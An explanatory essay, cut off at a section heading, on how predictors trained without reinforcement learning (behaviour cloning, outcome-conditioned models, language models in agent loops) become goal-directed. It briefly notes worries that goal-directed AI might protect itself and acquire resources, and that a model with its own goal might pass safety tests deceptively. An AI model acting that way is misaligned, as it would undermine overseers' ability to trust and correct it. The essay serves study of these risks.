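# How AI systems trained without reinforcement learning can become goal-directed agents, and how a language model that plans for a robot does so

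## What makes a system an agent, and where training comes in

A predictor is a machine-learning model that learns from data to estimate what comes next or what is missing, such as the next word of a text, the next frame of a video or an expert's next move. Its training contains no reward for the effects of its outputs. Engineers have nevertheless used predictors to build systems that work towards goals, such as writing and repairing software or steering robots around kitchens. AI safety researchers study how this happens because they expect much of the danger from advanced AI to come from systems that pursue goals competently. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give two reasons for this worry. Goal-directed behaviour can go badly wrong in conditions the designers never anticipated, and systems with very different goals may all acquire resources and protect themselves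 as a means to those goals.

Whether a system needs reward in training to become goal-directed depends on what training does to a model and on what "goal" means.

### What changes the weights

A neural network uses its weights, often billions of numbers, to compute an output from an input. Training changes the weights a little at a time, and kinds of training differ in the signal that determines the direction of each change.

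In supervised learning, the training signal is the network's error against a given correct answer. For a photograph labelled "cup", the network gives a probability to every label. The training algorithm measures how far the probability of "cup" fell short of 1 and shifts each weight in the direction that would have raised it. Behaviour cloning applies this procedure to actions. The input is what a demonstrator saw, and the correct output is what the demonstrator then did. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action, or the probabilities of actions, for each situation.

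In self-supervised learning, the algorithm hides part of the data and has the network predict it from the rest, so nobody needs to label the data (older texts count this as a kind of unsupervised learning). A language model receives the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}$, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its error on the actual next token is $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, which is zero if the model gave that token probability 1 and grows as the probability falls. The error does not depend on what would happen if somebody acted on the prediction.

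In reinforcement learning (RL), the network outputs an action, the surroundings respond, and the training algorithm receives a numerical reward rather than a correct answer to compare the action with. The algorithm then makes actions that led to higher reward more likely. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describe this as learning by trial and error, with human feedback as one possible source of the reward. For a language model, the action is a piece of text, and the reward often reflects how people rated similar texts. Only RL is designed so that the training signal depends on the effects of the network's own output.

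### Blocking the usual route

A system that reaches an outcome once may have done so by rote. A working test is to block its usual route and see whether it finds another to the same outcome. The idea appears in William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), in a passage quoted in The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*. Iron filings drawn to a magnet will press forever against a card covering its poles, whereas Romeo will climb a wall that separates him from Juliet. With the lover, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely".

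A system is goal-directed if it changes its actions as circumstances change, so that the same outcome still comes about. An agent is a goal-directed system whose outputs affect its surroundings.

A warehouse cart could replay the wheel turns recorded when somebody once drove it from the loading bay to a shelf. It would reach the shelf as long as nothing had moved. If there were a crate in the aisle, the cart would drive into it, and if the cart started a metre to the left, it would stop a metre to the left of the shelf.

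A thermostat set to 20 degrees is goal-directed, but only over a very narrow range of disturbances. If someone opens a window, the heater runs for longer, until the room is back at 20. But the thermostat can only switch the heater on and off, so if the heater breaks, it keeps closing the same circuit while the room cools. Some writers would not call it an agent. It fails the minimum for agency in the framework of *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), because it only compares the temperature with the setpoint and cannot appraise what the difference means.

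A navigation program adapts to a much wider range of changes. If a bridge closes, it computes a route over another, and if the driver misses a turn, it plans a new route from the car's current position. It needs up-to-date information to do this, since with an old map it will keep directing the driver to the closed bridge. By itself, the program only displays directions. It becomes part of an agent when a driver or the car's own controls follow them.

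These cases seem to differ more in degree than in kind. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, takes this view in a reply to the online essay *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, though he adds that several people disagree and see something closer to a threshold.

### A causal definition

Kenton and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. The definition is meant to exclude systems that succeed by accident. Their example is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but would be no bigger if the pipe were wider.

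Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares that can go left or right on an icy floor. It ends up on the side it aimed for with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so aiming right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and aiming left with probability 0.30. Aiming left becomes the better choice if the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1. It is also better if the cheese stays where it was but the mouse slips to the wrong side with probability 0.75, because a mouse that aims left will then usually slide right. A mouse that keeps aiming right after enough trials to learn of either change was acting out of habit, whereas an agent would switch to aiming left.

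In the formal version, every ordinary variable (the mouse's choice, its position, whether it gets the cheese) has a mechanism variable that sets how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. An experimenter changes one mechanism, holds the others fixed and checks whether the mouse's decision rule changes. A further experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from the means to it. If the experimenter cuts the link between the mouse's position and the cheese, the mouse no longer has a reason to respond to changes in the ice, so position was only a means. The procedure identifies the cheese as the goal because it leads to nothing further in the model, which leaves no link to cut.

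By this standard, a thermostat that has already been built is not an agent. If its heater were rewired to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat RL the same way. The training process is an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the resulting policy, once its weights are frozen, is generally not an agent.

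Whether a system counts as an agent therefore depends heavily on where one draws its boundary, which the definition leaves to the user. The definition also doesn't specify what counts as the policy. When a bridge closes, a navigation program's map changes but its code does not. If we treat the map as one of the program's inputs, the policy is the same and gives a different action for a different input. If we treat it as a fact about where actions lead, the policy has changed. The same question arises for a language model with frozen weights, because one sentence in its prompt about the rewired heater may change what it recommends.

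Ryan Carey raised a similar objection in a comment on zac_kenton's (2022) Alignment Forum summary of the paper. He asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether anything inside an ant that joins a fight represents a wish to protect the queen. He doubted that such questions have right answers, and thought the definition showed how hard it is to identify agents more than how to do it. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replied that a reflex reflects a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from the humans who designed it. He hoped to say more about "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves, but called his thoughts on them half-developed.

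The choice of variables also matters. If the diagram omits the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as the goal. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel and colleagues generalise this point, arguing that whether a system is an agent depends on prior choices about its boundary, which causal variables to use, what counts as pursuing a goal and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency then belongs to the observer's perspective and can no longer be an objective feature of the system. That seems too strong. Once two observers have agreed on a boundary and a set of variables, they can test whether the thermostat's switching changes after the rewiring, and both will get the same result.

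*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024; Everitt is again a co-author) raises the more practical objection that someone has to label by hand which variables are mechanisms, and that the answer is only yes or no. It proposes a graded measure of how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it optimises a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. With two directions to choose from, a mouse that always goes to the cheese scores log 2, about 0.69. One that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores zero. The measure covers only the conditions in which someone observes the system, and the paper allows that interventions like those of Kenton's team may be needed to tell true goals from spurious ones. The matter was still far from settled in September 2026, when *Math for AI safety* (2026) was inviting mathematicians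 to work towards precise definitions of an AI system's goals and beliefs.

### The component and the assembled system

How a component was trained is a separate question from what the assembled system does, though the two are easy to confuse. Wissuchek and Zschech, for instance, present RL as a step beyond supervised learning towards agency. Yet they rank systems built on large models as more agentic still, and those models learn from vast datasets by self-supervision, with RL from human feedback as a later refinement.

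RL can produce something close to a reflex. If a small network is rewarded for pressing the left lever whenever a lamp lights, and its weights are then frozen, it will keep pressing the left lever even after only the right one earns a reward. Psychologists would call that a habit. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* quotes a standard RL textbook, which says that antecedent stimuli control habits, while consequences control goal-directed behaviour. The essay tentatively matches habit with model-free RL, in which a system learns from experience without building a model of its environment. Shah replied that the game-playing systems OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and AlphaZero without its tree search are model-free but still seem fairly goal-directed. So even within RL, knowing the type of training method is not enough to tell whether a system is goal-directed.

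Nor does goal pursuit require RL. The navigation program needs no training at all, and the same goes for chess programs that search ahead through possible moves. A robot programmed to keep its right hand on the wall will get out of any maze whose walls all connect, with no model of the maze. (*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which bases its definition on that of Kenton and colleagues, would exclude this robot, since it requires a system to represent how actions relate to outcomes.)

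Shah describes two tic-tac-toe programs. One chooses its move by looking ahead through the game, and the other looks the move up in a giant table. They play exactly the same games unless the rules change. If both were told that three in a row now loses, only the program that looks ahead could use the information.

A system can pursue a goal that none of its parts has on its own. Kenton and colleagues analyse an RL arrangement called actor-critic, in which a critic estimates how much reward each available action would bring and an actor takes the action the critic rates highest. The critic's only objective is to make its estimates match the reward that arrives. Together the two parts choose actions for the sake of reward, though neither does so alone. An apparently reasonable diagram that treats the actor as mere machinery leads to the false conclusion that the system is not trying to influence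 its surroundings.

### Five routes, and the step from text to action

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described five ways to get goal-directed behaviour from a language model. He was answering a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, *how would a language model become goal directed*, from someone who saw no reason why a model that predicts text would start trying to achieve things in the real world.

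1. The model may imitate the behaviour of an agent.
2. People may use the model to predict which actions would have led to a given outcome. Christiano's template is "At 8 pm X happened, because at 7 pm ____".
3. A sufficiently powerful model may carry out goal-directed computation internally in order to predict better, and this may generalise in unpredictable ways.
4. Developers may fine-tune the model with RL, which can strengthen one of the other routes or create goal-directed behaviour from scratch.
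5. An outer loop, a program that calls the model again and again, may have it predict the consequences of many actions and then select an action by its consequences.

Imitation, outcome prediction and outer loops use a finished predictor without changing its weights. Internal goal-directed computation can develop during training, and RL fine-tuning is itself a form of training. Christiano thought imitation was probably the most common route at the time, and not very risky if the model imitates someone with good aims. He expected people to turn to outcome prediction, RL and outer loops because these are more productive. He called internal goal-directed computation significantly more speculative, with no concerning examples so far, but the most worrying if it occurs, because a model with its own goal might do well in safety tests as a means to that goal. He added that the list was not exhaustive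 and that real cases would probably mix several routes.

The questioner objected that imitating an agent's words is different from acting as one, and that the list seemed to assume "a jump by the language model from outputting text to having behavior". Outcome prediction could supply an oracle for an actor such as a company, but the questioner asked how the oracle itself would become an actor. Months later, another reader was still asking for an answer.

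For a language model to act, something outside it has to carry out the text it produces. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) includes an environment interface in its definition of an agent, meaning the set of available actions and the observations that can come back. In practice, a program puts a goal and a description of the current situation into the model's prompt. The model outputs a line of text, perhaps the name of a file to open. The program checks that line against a list of permitted commands, runs the command and adds the result to the prompt, and the model then produces its next line. In SayCan, Google's 2022 kitchen robot system, the text names a physical skill and a controller turns it into motor commands. A person who reads the output and follows it can also serve as the interface.

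Without the interface, the same model with the same weights only produces text. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) does not count basic chatbots as agents, because a simple mapping from input to output does not meaningfully and persistently alter its environment. If the system can send commands but never receives their results, it resembles the warehouse cart, which can act but cannot detect that the aisle is blocked. The person who asked the original question wrote in the thread in 2026 that it now seemed "blindingly obvious" how people can repurpose language models as agents.

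Most language models that companies deploy in 2026 have had RL, so when one of them works around an obstacle, the persistence may come from the loop, from the RL or from both. Evidence about predictors therefore has to come from systems trained without RL, such as a base model, which is a language model straight from self-supervised training, or a policy that learned only by behaviour cloning. One also has to check every component, because a robot's language model may have had no RL while the controller that carries out its instructions, or the component that scores its options, learned from reward.

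## Models trained on examples: copying an agent and asking for an outcome

The most direct way to get goal-directed behaviour from a predictor is to train it on recordings of someone pursuing a goal, then carry out the actions it predicts. In behaviour cloning, each recording is a trajectory, a series of situations and the demonstrator's actions in them, with no rewards. The network receives the history $h_t$, everything up to and including the situation at step $t$, and predicts the demonstrator's next action $a_t$. Its error is $-\log P(a_t \mid h_t)$, as for a language model's next word.

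To use the trained network, a program gives it the current history, samples an action from $P(a_t \mid h_t)$, carries it out, adds the new situation to the history and repeats. Sampling preserves the mix of habits in the data. If drivers passed an obstacle on the left in 70% of the recordings and on the right in the rest, the copy will also pass on the left about 70% of the time. A network that outputs a single steering angle and learns from squared error does worse. If half the drivers swerved 30 degrees left and half swerved 30 degrees right, it minimizes its average squared error by steering straight into the obstacle.

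Suppose the warehouse cart, instead of replaying a single drive, is controlled by a network trained on 500 drives, some of which went around crates. Each action depends on the current camera image. When a crate blocks the aisle, the network outputs roughly what drivers did at blocked aisles, and the cart reaches the shelf by another route. The cart passes the working test for goal-directedness, even though nothing in its training rewarded reaching the shelf.

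It is harder to predict what the network will do when it meets an obstacle unlike any in the recordings. It may have learned only a large set of responses to familiar scenes. But the drivers were all heading for the shelf, so a network that computes which way leads to the shelf can predict their actions even in scenes that memorised responses don't cover. Predicting a goal-seeker well in new situations may therefore require much of the computation that the goal-seeker does. A low error on the recordings doesn't show that a network has learned this computation, since memorised responses could achieve it too.

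Even a good copy differs from the original in ways that matter for safety. If the drivers start delivering to the loading bay, the frozen network will keep driving to the shelf, unless the recordings show drivers following changing instructions and the network receives the instruction as an input. Further training on the same recordings also makes the network choose more like the drivers, mistakes included, whereas a driver who becomes more skilful gets to the shelf sooner.

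### How small errors compound

In imitation, unlike ordinary prediction, the network's outputs determine its later inputs. A slightly wrong turn takes the cart to a position that no driver was ever in. The training data don't constrain the network's output there, so the network is more likely to make another error, which may take the cart even further from the positions in the data.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the worst case. Let a task last $T$ steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let the copy choose a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the expert encounters. Then

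$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon,$$

where $J(\hat\pi)$ and $J(\pi^*)$ are the expected total costs of the copy and the expert. The square comes from adding up the consequences of a first mistake. A mistake at step $t$ can spoil all the remaining $T - t$ steps, and there are $T$ steps at which it might happen. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, a copy that recovered at once from each mistake would pay about 0.1 in total. If every first mistake were irrecoverable, it would pay about 5, and the bound allows up to 10. For some tasks the cost really does grow with the square of the length.

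Their remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). After a first round of cloning, the learned policy controls the system, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The new pairs join the dataset, the network trains again on everything, and the cycle repeats. The dataset then includes examples of how to get back on course. The policy's shortfall relative to the expert is now roughly $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the shortfall if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. This is a large improvement when the expert can recover within a few steps, but if a single error ruins the rest of the task, $u$ itself grows with $T$ and there is no gain. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in $T$, even if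 it can ask the expert what to do.

Later theoretical results are more favorable for plain cloning, at least when the possible actions form a discrete list. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, assume that the network can represent the expert exactly, that it trains on the logarithmic error given above, and that it uses the same weights at every step. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy then grows only in proportion to the length of the task. The quadratic growth returns if each step may have its own policy, and it can also return if the expert acts partly at random. In their experiments, which scaled the reward to the task's length, copies of RL-trained experts in a simulated walking task and an Atari game fell no further behind the experts on longer tasks.

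Imitation is harder for robots because motor commands are continuous, so a network can match them closely but almost never exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that damps out disturbances when left alone. Their proof uses two systems that a learner cannot tell apart from the demonstrations, where a correction that steadies one destabilises the other. Sending no command would be safe in both, but would not imitate the expert. On a simulated system built to be hard in this way, random commands ended up with smaller errors than any of the trained policies.

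The result applies to any method that learns only from the expert's recordings, as long as the policy it produces is smooth and deterministic, or adds the same noise everywhere. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) therefore examines remedies outside the learning procedure. One is action chunking, in which the network predicts several actions at once and the robot executes them without using new camera images in between. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, chunks of four or eight actions reduced the growth of errors. They also prove that simple cloning does well if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. These findings are relevant to many current robots, including those controlled by vision-language-action models, because such robots learn largely from demonstrations.

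### A chess network with a search engine as its teacher

An older case is a chess network that became a strong player after training only on labelled examples. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used only the positions from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. They labelled these positions with Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, which finds its moves by searching through possible continuations. For each of about 530 million positions, Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move and estimated the percentage chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion labels and would have taken a single copy of the engine about 8,864 days.

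The largest network had 270 million parameters. It received a position and a move, and learned to predict which of 128 equal ranges the engine's winning percentage fell into. In play, a program had the network evaluate every legal move and then made the one with the highest expected winning percentage, without looking further ahead. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so memorisation cannot explain the puzzle result.

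That network predicted the value of each move, so it was not strictly a behaviour clone. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a clone that predicted only the engine's preferred move. Among smaller models they compared, the clone solved 65.7% of the puzzles and the value predictor solved 83.3%. Most of the gap seems to come from the value predictor having more training data, because each position provides only one best move but a value for every legal move.

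No part of this chain learned from reward. Stockfish's own evaluation network learned from the estimates of an earlier version of Stockfish, which relied on human rules of thumb. Yet the finished player fits William James's description of a fixed end and a variable path. When an opponent blocks one line of attack, the player finds another, even in positions that never occurred in training. It learned this skill from labels that the engine produced by search, and the paper notes that a network trained this way is unlikely to do much better than its teacher.

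The network sometimes failed to finish a winning game, partly because its labels left out how far away checkmate was. If Stockfish saw a forced checkmate, the label was 100%, whether mate was three moves away or five. Several winning moves could therefore get the same top rating, and the network had no record of its previous moves, so it might switch between winning plans until the game ended in a draw or even a loss. In one game it passed over a mate in three for the start of a mate in five, and nothing ensured that it would continue with that plan on its next turn. Ruoss and colleagues patched the problem by letting Stockfish choose whenever the five best moves all rated above 99%, which would have been unnecessary for a program that searched for the shortest mate.

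*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, published the same year (2024) by the team behind the engine Leela Chess Zero, describes a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) designed for strong play. Ruoss and colleagues say that versions similar in size to their own networks outperform them with less computation.

### When the demonstrator knows something the copy doesn't

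The errors in the cart example come from imperfect learning. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes an error that remains even if the network predicts the demonstrator perfectly. In its smallest example, there are two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert has been told which box holds the prize and always opens that one, so every recording shows an opened box with a prize inside.

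A network trained on these recordings learns two correct facts about the expert. The expert opens box 1 half the time, and whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the position of the prize and $a$ for the opened box,

$$P(\theta = 1 \mid a = 1) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1.$$

Now the network itself has to choose a box, without information about where the prize is. It picks each box with probability one half. Suppose it picks box 1. The program adds that choice to the history, and the network then assigns probability 1 to finding the prize there, as it would have done for box 2. The true probability is one half, because the choice was random. The network has processed its own choice as if an informed expert had made it, which Ortega and colleagues call a self-delusion.

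Their repair is to treat the choice as an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$ in the mathematics of cause and effect. An intervention sets a variable from outside and cuts its link to whatever normally causes it. The choice then provides no evidence about the position of the prize, which stays at one half for each box, and

$$P(\text{prize} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = 1)) = 1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12.$$

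This calculation assumes that someone hid the prize before the expert chose. If an assistant instead put the prize into whichever box the player pointed at, the recordings would look identical, but the right answer would be 1. The recordings of boxes and prizes alone therefore do not show which calculation applies.

The mistake affects only the prediction when there is a single choice, but it affects behaviour when there is a series of choices, as a second example in the paper shows. The best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best, but is a little careless, picks it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the copy tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice as the expert's, that choice is six times as likely if machine 3 is the best as it is if another machine is. The loss is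 only a third as likely, so together the choice and the loss double the odds that machine 3 is the best, even though it failed to pay. If the copy treats its choice as an intervention, only the loss counts as evidence, and the odds fall to a third of what they were.

Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times, for twenty rounds each time. Of the three copies that counted their own choices as evidence, one settled on the best machine, another played machine 3 nineteen times and won five times, and the last spent most of its rounds on machine 2. All three copies that treated their choices as interventions were mostly playing the best machine by the end. These few runs are only an illustration, but they agree with the calculation.

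The error disappears if the copy can see everything that guided the expert, and it is negligible if the copy can see nearly everything. When the prize is visible, the expert's choice adds no information about where it is, so conditioning on the choice gives the same prediction as intervening. In chess, the teacher and the copy can both see the whole board. A driver's destination may be obvious from the instruction on the screen. Ortega and colleagues expect many practical domains to be like this.

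It grows when the recordings leave out the reasons for what people did. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this for language models with an imagined fast-food assistant that says the menu has cheeseburgers. A customer points out that the menu has tacos, and the assistant agrees, but when someone next asks what is on the menu, it says cheeseburgers again. It repeats the mistake because its own earlier sentence is in the prompt, in the same form as text from a person who had read the menu.

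A network can learn the right behaviour if an expert is present during training. The network makes its own choice, the expert says what they would have done at that point, and the training algorithm scores the network on the probability it gave to the expert's action. This resembles DAgger, but DAgger exists to cover unfamiliar situations and would be of little use to a perfect predictor, whereas here even a perfect predictor needs the expert. The method fails with recordings alone, because once the network opens a different box from the expert's, the rest of the recording doesn't show what would have followed the network's choice. Ortega and colleagues called learning from recordings alone an open problem. The problem arises wherever the demonstrator had information hidden from the network, including when developers fine-tune language models on transcripts of agents at work.

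### Asking for an outcome

A copy of many demonstrators performs at about their average level. The recordings usually also contain better and worse attempts, and a model that has learned how attempts relate to results can give the actions that went with good ones. Bayes' rule describes how. For an action $a$ in situation $s$ and a requested outcome $g$,

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{P(a \mid s)\, P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}.$$

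The first factor in the numerator is the cloned policy, which is how often people took this action in this situation. The second is how often the outcome followed when they did. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a quarter of drivers took the side aisle and 80% of them arrived on time, while the rest took the main aisle and 40% of them arrived on time. Asking for an on-time arrival then raises the side aisle's probability from 0.25 to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4. An engineer can attach the outcome to each recording and train a network to predict the action from the situation and the outcome, without computing the factors separately.

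In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) built such a network for games and simulated robots. Each recording comes with a reward for every step. For each step, the program computes the return-to-go, the sum of all rewards from that step to the end, and places it before the situation and the action. The network receives the last few dozen steps in this form and is trained to predict the recorded action. Reward is thus a label on the data, and the training signal is still the error in predicting the recorded action.

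To use the network, someone specifies the return they want. The network outputs an action, and the program carries it out and subtracts the reward received from the remaining return. If the request was for 10 points and the first move earned 4, the next request is for 6. The network's next action depends on this remainder and the new situation, so the original request continues to affect its actions as circumstances change.

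A small example in the paper shows that the result can be better than anything in the data. Chen and colleagues trained a model on random walks between connected points, none of them aimed at finding the shortest route, with a reward of −1 for each step taken before reaching the goal. When the model then generated the highest possible return at each point and a matching action, it produced shortest paths.

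In larger tests, the Decision Transformer's advantage over plain cloning depended on how varied the data were. Chen and colleagues used recordings of simulated robots, with scores scaled so that 100 matches an expert. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, cloning scored 43.1 and the Decision Transformer 42.6 on data from one mediocre policy. On data gathered while a policy was still learning, which mixes clumsy and competent attempts, cloning scored 4.3 and the Decision Transformer 36.6. Averaged over the nine standard robot datasets, the scores were 46.4 for cloning, 74.7 for the Decision Transformer and 63.9 for CQL, then a leading method for RL on recorded data. The Atari results were mixed. In Breakout the Decision Transformer scored 267.5 against 138.9 for cloning, but in Qbert it scored only 15.4 against CQL's 104.2. The Atari recordings came from an RL system in training, so RL had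 produced the behaviour, though it wasn't used to train the network.

Chen and colleagues also asked whether the Decision Transformer was simply cloning the better recordings. They trained clones on only the best 10%, 25% or 40% of the data, and with plentiful data the best of these could match or beat the RL methods. The Decision Transformer was usually competitive with the best clone. Finding the right percentage requires trying each clone in the real task, though, while the Decision Transformer is a single network that needs only a different request.

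The outcome can also be a place or a description. If a driver sets out for shelf 4 and ends up at shelf 7, the recording still shows one way to reach shelf 7, so relabelling it with shelf 7 as the goal makes it a correct example. If every recording is relabelled this way, a model can learn to reach many places from data in which nobody reached the intended one. The essay *Just Ask for Generalization* describes the same method with language. People watch a robot's past movements and write down what it accomplished, and a network learns to produce movements from those descriptions. At test time, someone types a new description.

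The essay argues that engineers might prefer this to RL because a network can absorb huge and varied datasets through supervised learning, whereas RL needs many attempts to estimate whether a change to the policy helped, and more of them as tasks become more varied. It also reports that the author's colleagues tried two RL methods for recorded data on large robotics problems and found them harder to get working than plain cloning. Its recommendation is to learn all the policies in the data, good and bad, and then "just ask nicely" for the best one. Makers of self-driving cars do something similar when they model good and bad drivers together and deploy only the imitation of the good ones.

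### Lucky outcomes and missing examples

The trouble with asking for an outcome is that outcomes also depend on luck. Take a choice between a safe action that always pays 6 and a gamble that pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The recordings contain both equally often. Someone who wants the best result asks for 10, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{gamble} \mid 10) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0} = 1.$$

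The model always gambles and earns 1 on average, when the safe action would have earned 6. It has correctly learned from the data that everyone who got 10 had gambled. An RL method that estimates the average reward of each action would choose the safe action, because 6 is higher than 1.

More data of the same kind will not help, but a different request might. Asking for exactly 6 always gives the safe action. Asking for "at least 6" gives it with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.91, for an average return of about 5.5. But to choose the right request, we have to know which returns are available without luck, and in a long task that is much of what we hoped to learn.

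Ortega and colleagues trace this to the same cause as the prize-or-frog error. The user chooses which outcome to specify, and the model treats that choice as evidence. Given a return of 10, it assigns probability 1 to the gamble being one of the winning ones and acts accordingly, even though the user's request doesn't change the odds.

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes an ideal outcome-conditioned model as a family of policies, one for each requested return. It credits this description to Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, whose paper *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) examines the method's limits. As the gamble shows, the family behaves as intended only if the outcome depends mostly on what the system does and very little on chance. Chess meets this requirement, apart from uncertainty about the opponent's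 moves, but card games do not.

The data must also contain the requested outcome, starting from the current situation. Suppose one driver takes 2 minutes to reach a junction and 5 more to reach the shelf, for a total of 7. A second driver takes 6 minutes to reach the junction and 2 more to reach the shelf, for a total of 8. The two faster halves together would take 4 minutes, but nobody made that trip, so a model asked at the start for a 4-minute trip has no example to draw on. If the request is for 7 minutes, the cart goes quickly to the junction, the program subtracts the 2 minutes used, and the remaining request for 5 minutes matches the slower way to the shelf.

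Joining the good parts of different recordings is called stitching. Many RL methods do it automatically, because they estimate the best achievable result from each point and work backwards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the inability to stitch "the central limitation" of the Decision Transformer approach. The shortest-path demonstration seems to avoid this problem by generating a new highest possible return at every point. At the junction, the model would then request 2 minutes rather than 5 and take the quick way to the shelf. In a game of chance, the same method would request the luckiest result at every step.

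Work from 2026 has tended to add parts to the original design. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* adds guidance from a Q-function, which estimates the average future reward after each action. In the example above, a correct Q-function gives 6 for the safe action and 1 for the gamble, a comparison the plain method leaves out. Q-functions are also central to much of RL, so it is less accurate to describe the modified system as trained without RL. *Decision Titan* (2026) addresses memory, because a Decision Transformer receives only a fixed number of recent steps. The paper still says that the original achieves competitive results on Atari and simulated robots, and that it avoids much of the instability that comes from estimating future rewards.

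### How near its data a conditioned model stays

Some people expect outcome conditioning to be safer than RL. RL pushes a policy towards whatever earns reward, including methods nobody has tried or would approve of. A conditioned model chooses among actions the demonstrators took. If no one in the recordings disabled an alarm, $P(a \mid s)$ is zero for that action, and no request can raise it.

Bayes' rule makes the argument more exact. Since $P(g \mid s, a)$ is at most 1,

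$$P(a \mid s, g) \le \frac{P(a \mid s)}{P(g \mid s)}.$$

Asking for an outcome that occurred in half of the recordings can at most double the probability of any action, while asking for one that occurred in one of every thousand can multiply it by up to a thousand. The protection is therefore strong for ordinary requests but weak for ambitious ones, which people have the most reason to make.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 recorded delivery shifts, drivers skipped a compulsory safety stop in 100. Only 10 shifts finished without any delay, and drivers skipped the stop in 6 of those. A model that copies all the drivers would skip the stop 1% of the time, while a model asked for a shift without delays would skip it 60% of the time. Every action the second model takes has a precedent in the data, but overall it behaves like a small, reckless minority of the drivers.

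The bound also assumes exact probabilities, which a network only approximates. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) reports that users of the Decision Transformer generally request a return above the theoretical maximum to improve performance. No recording has such a return, so $P(g \mid s)$ is zero and the formula is undefined. What the network then does depends on how it generalises. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that performance rose with the requested return up to about the best return in the dataset. Beyond that point, the Decision Transformer stayed reliable, while a simpler return-conditioned network called RvS got much worse. Networks that failed in these benchmarks typically did the task badly and showed no sign of a clever new strategy, which is mildly reassuring. But the benchmarks are small simulated tasks, and *Just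 Ask for Generalization* recommends the method because a large network might do well on requests that go beyond its data.

Some RL methods also stay close to their data. According to Chen and colleagues, most of the RL methods they compared against either restrict the policy's actions or deliberately assign pessimistic values. Such methods learn from recordings without trying anything new. A conditioned model is not clearly more cautious than these methods, and in the gamble it takes the riskier action. It differs more from RL that learns by acting, because that kind of RL gathers new data as it goes.

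Even that difference shrinks if developers use conditioning repeatedly, letting the model act on an ambitious request, adding the resulting trajectories to the dataset, and training again. The limit on how far probabilities can rise then applies to each round separately. If the outcome requested in each round occurs one time in twenty, an action could become up to 20 times as likely after one round and up to 8,000 times as likely after three, as long as its probability stays below 1. Each round makes actions more likely because they led to high reward, which is the definition of reinforcement learning.

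## Adding a search procedure to a model that only predicts

A model asked for an outcome draws its actions from what demonstrators did. Engineers can instead use a model only to predict the consequences of actions and have a separate program choose the action. This approach needs three parts, none of which has to learn from reward. A world model predicts what will follow from a given action. A distance measure calculates how far a predicted result is from the goal. A search procedure tries many actions, or sequences of actions, in the world model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

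### A chess program with hand-written parts

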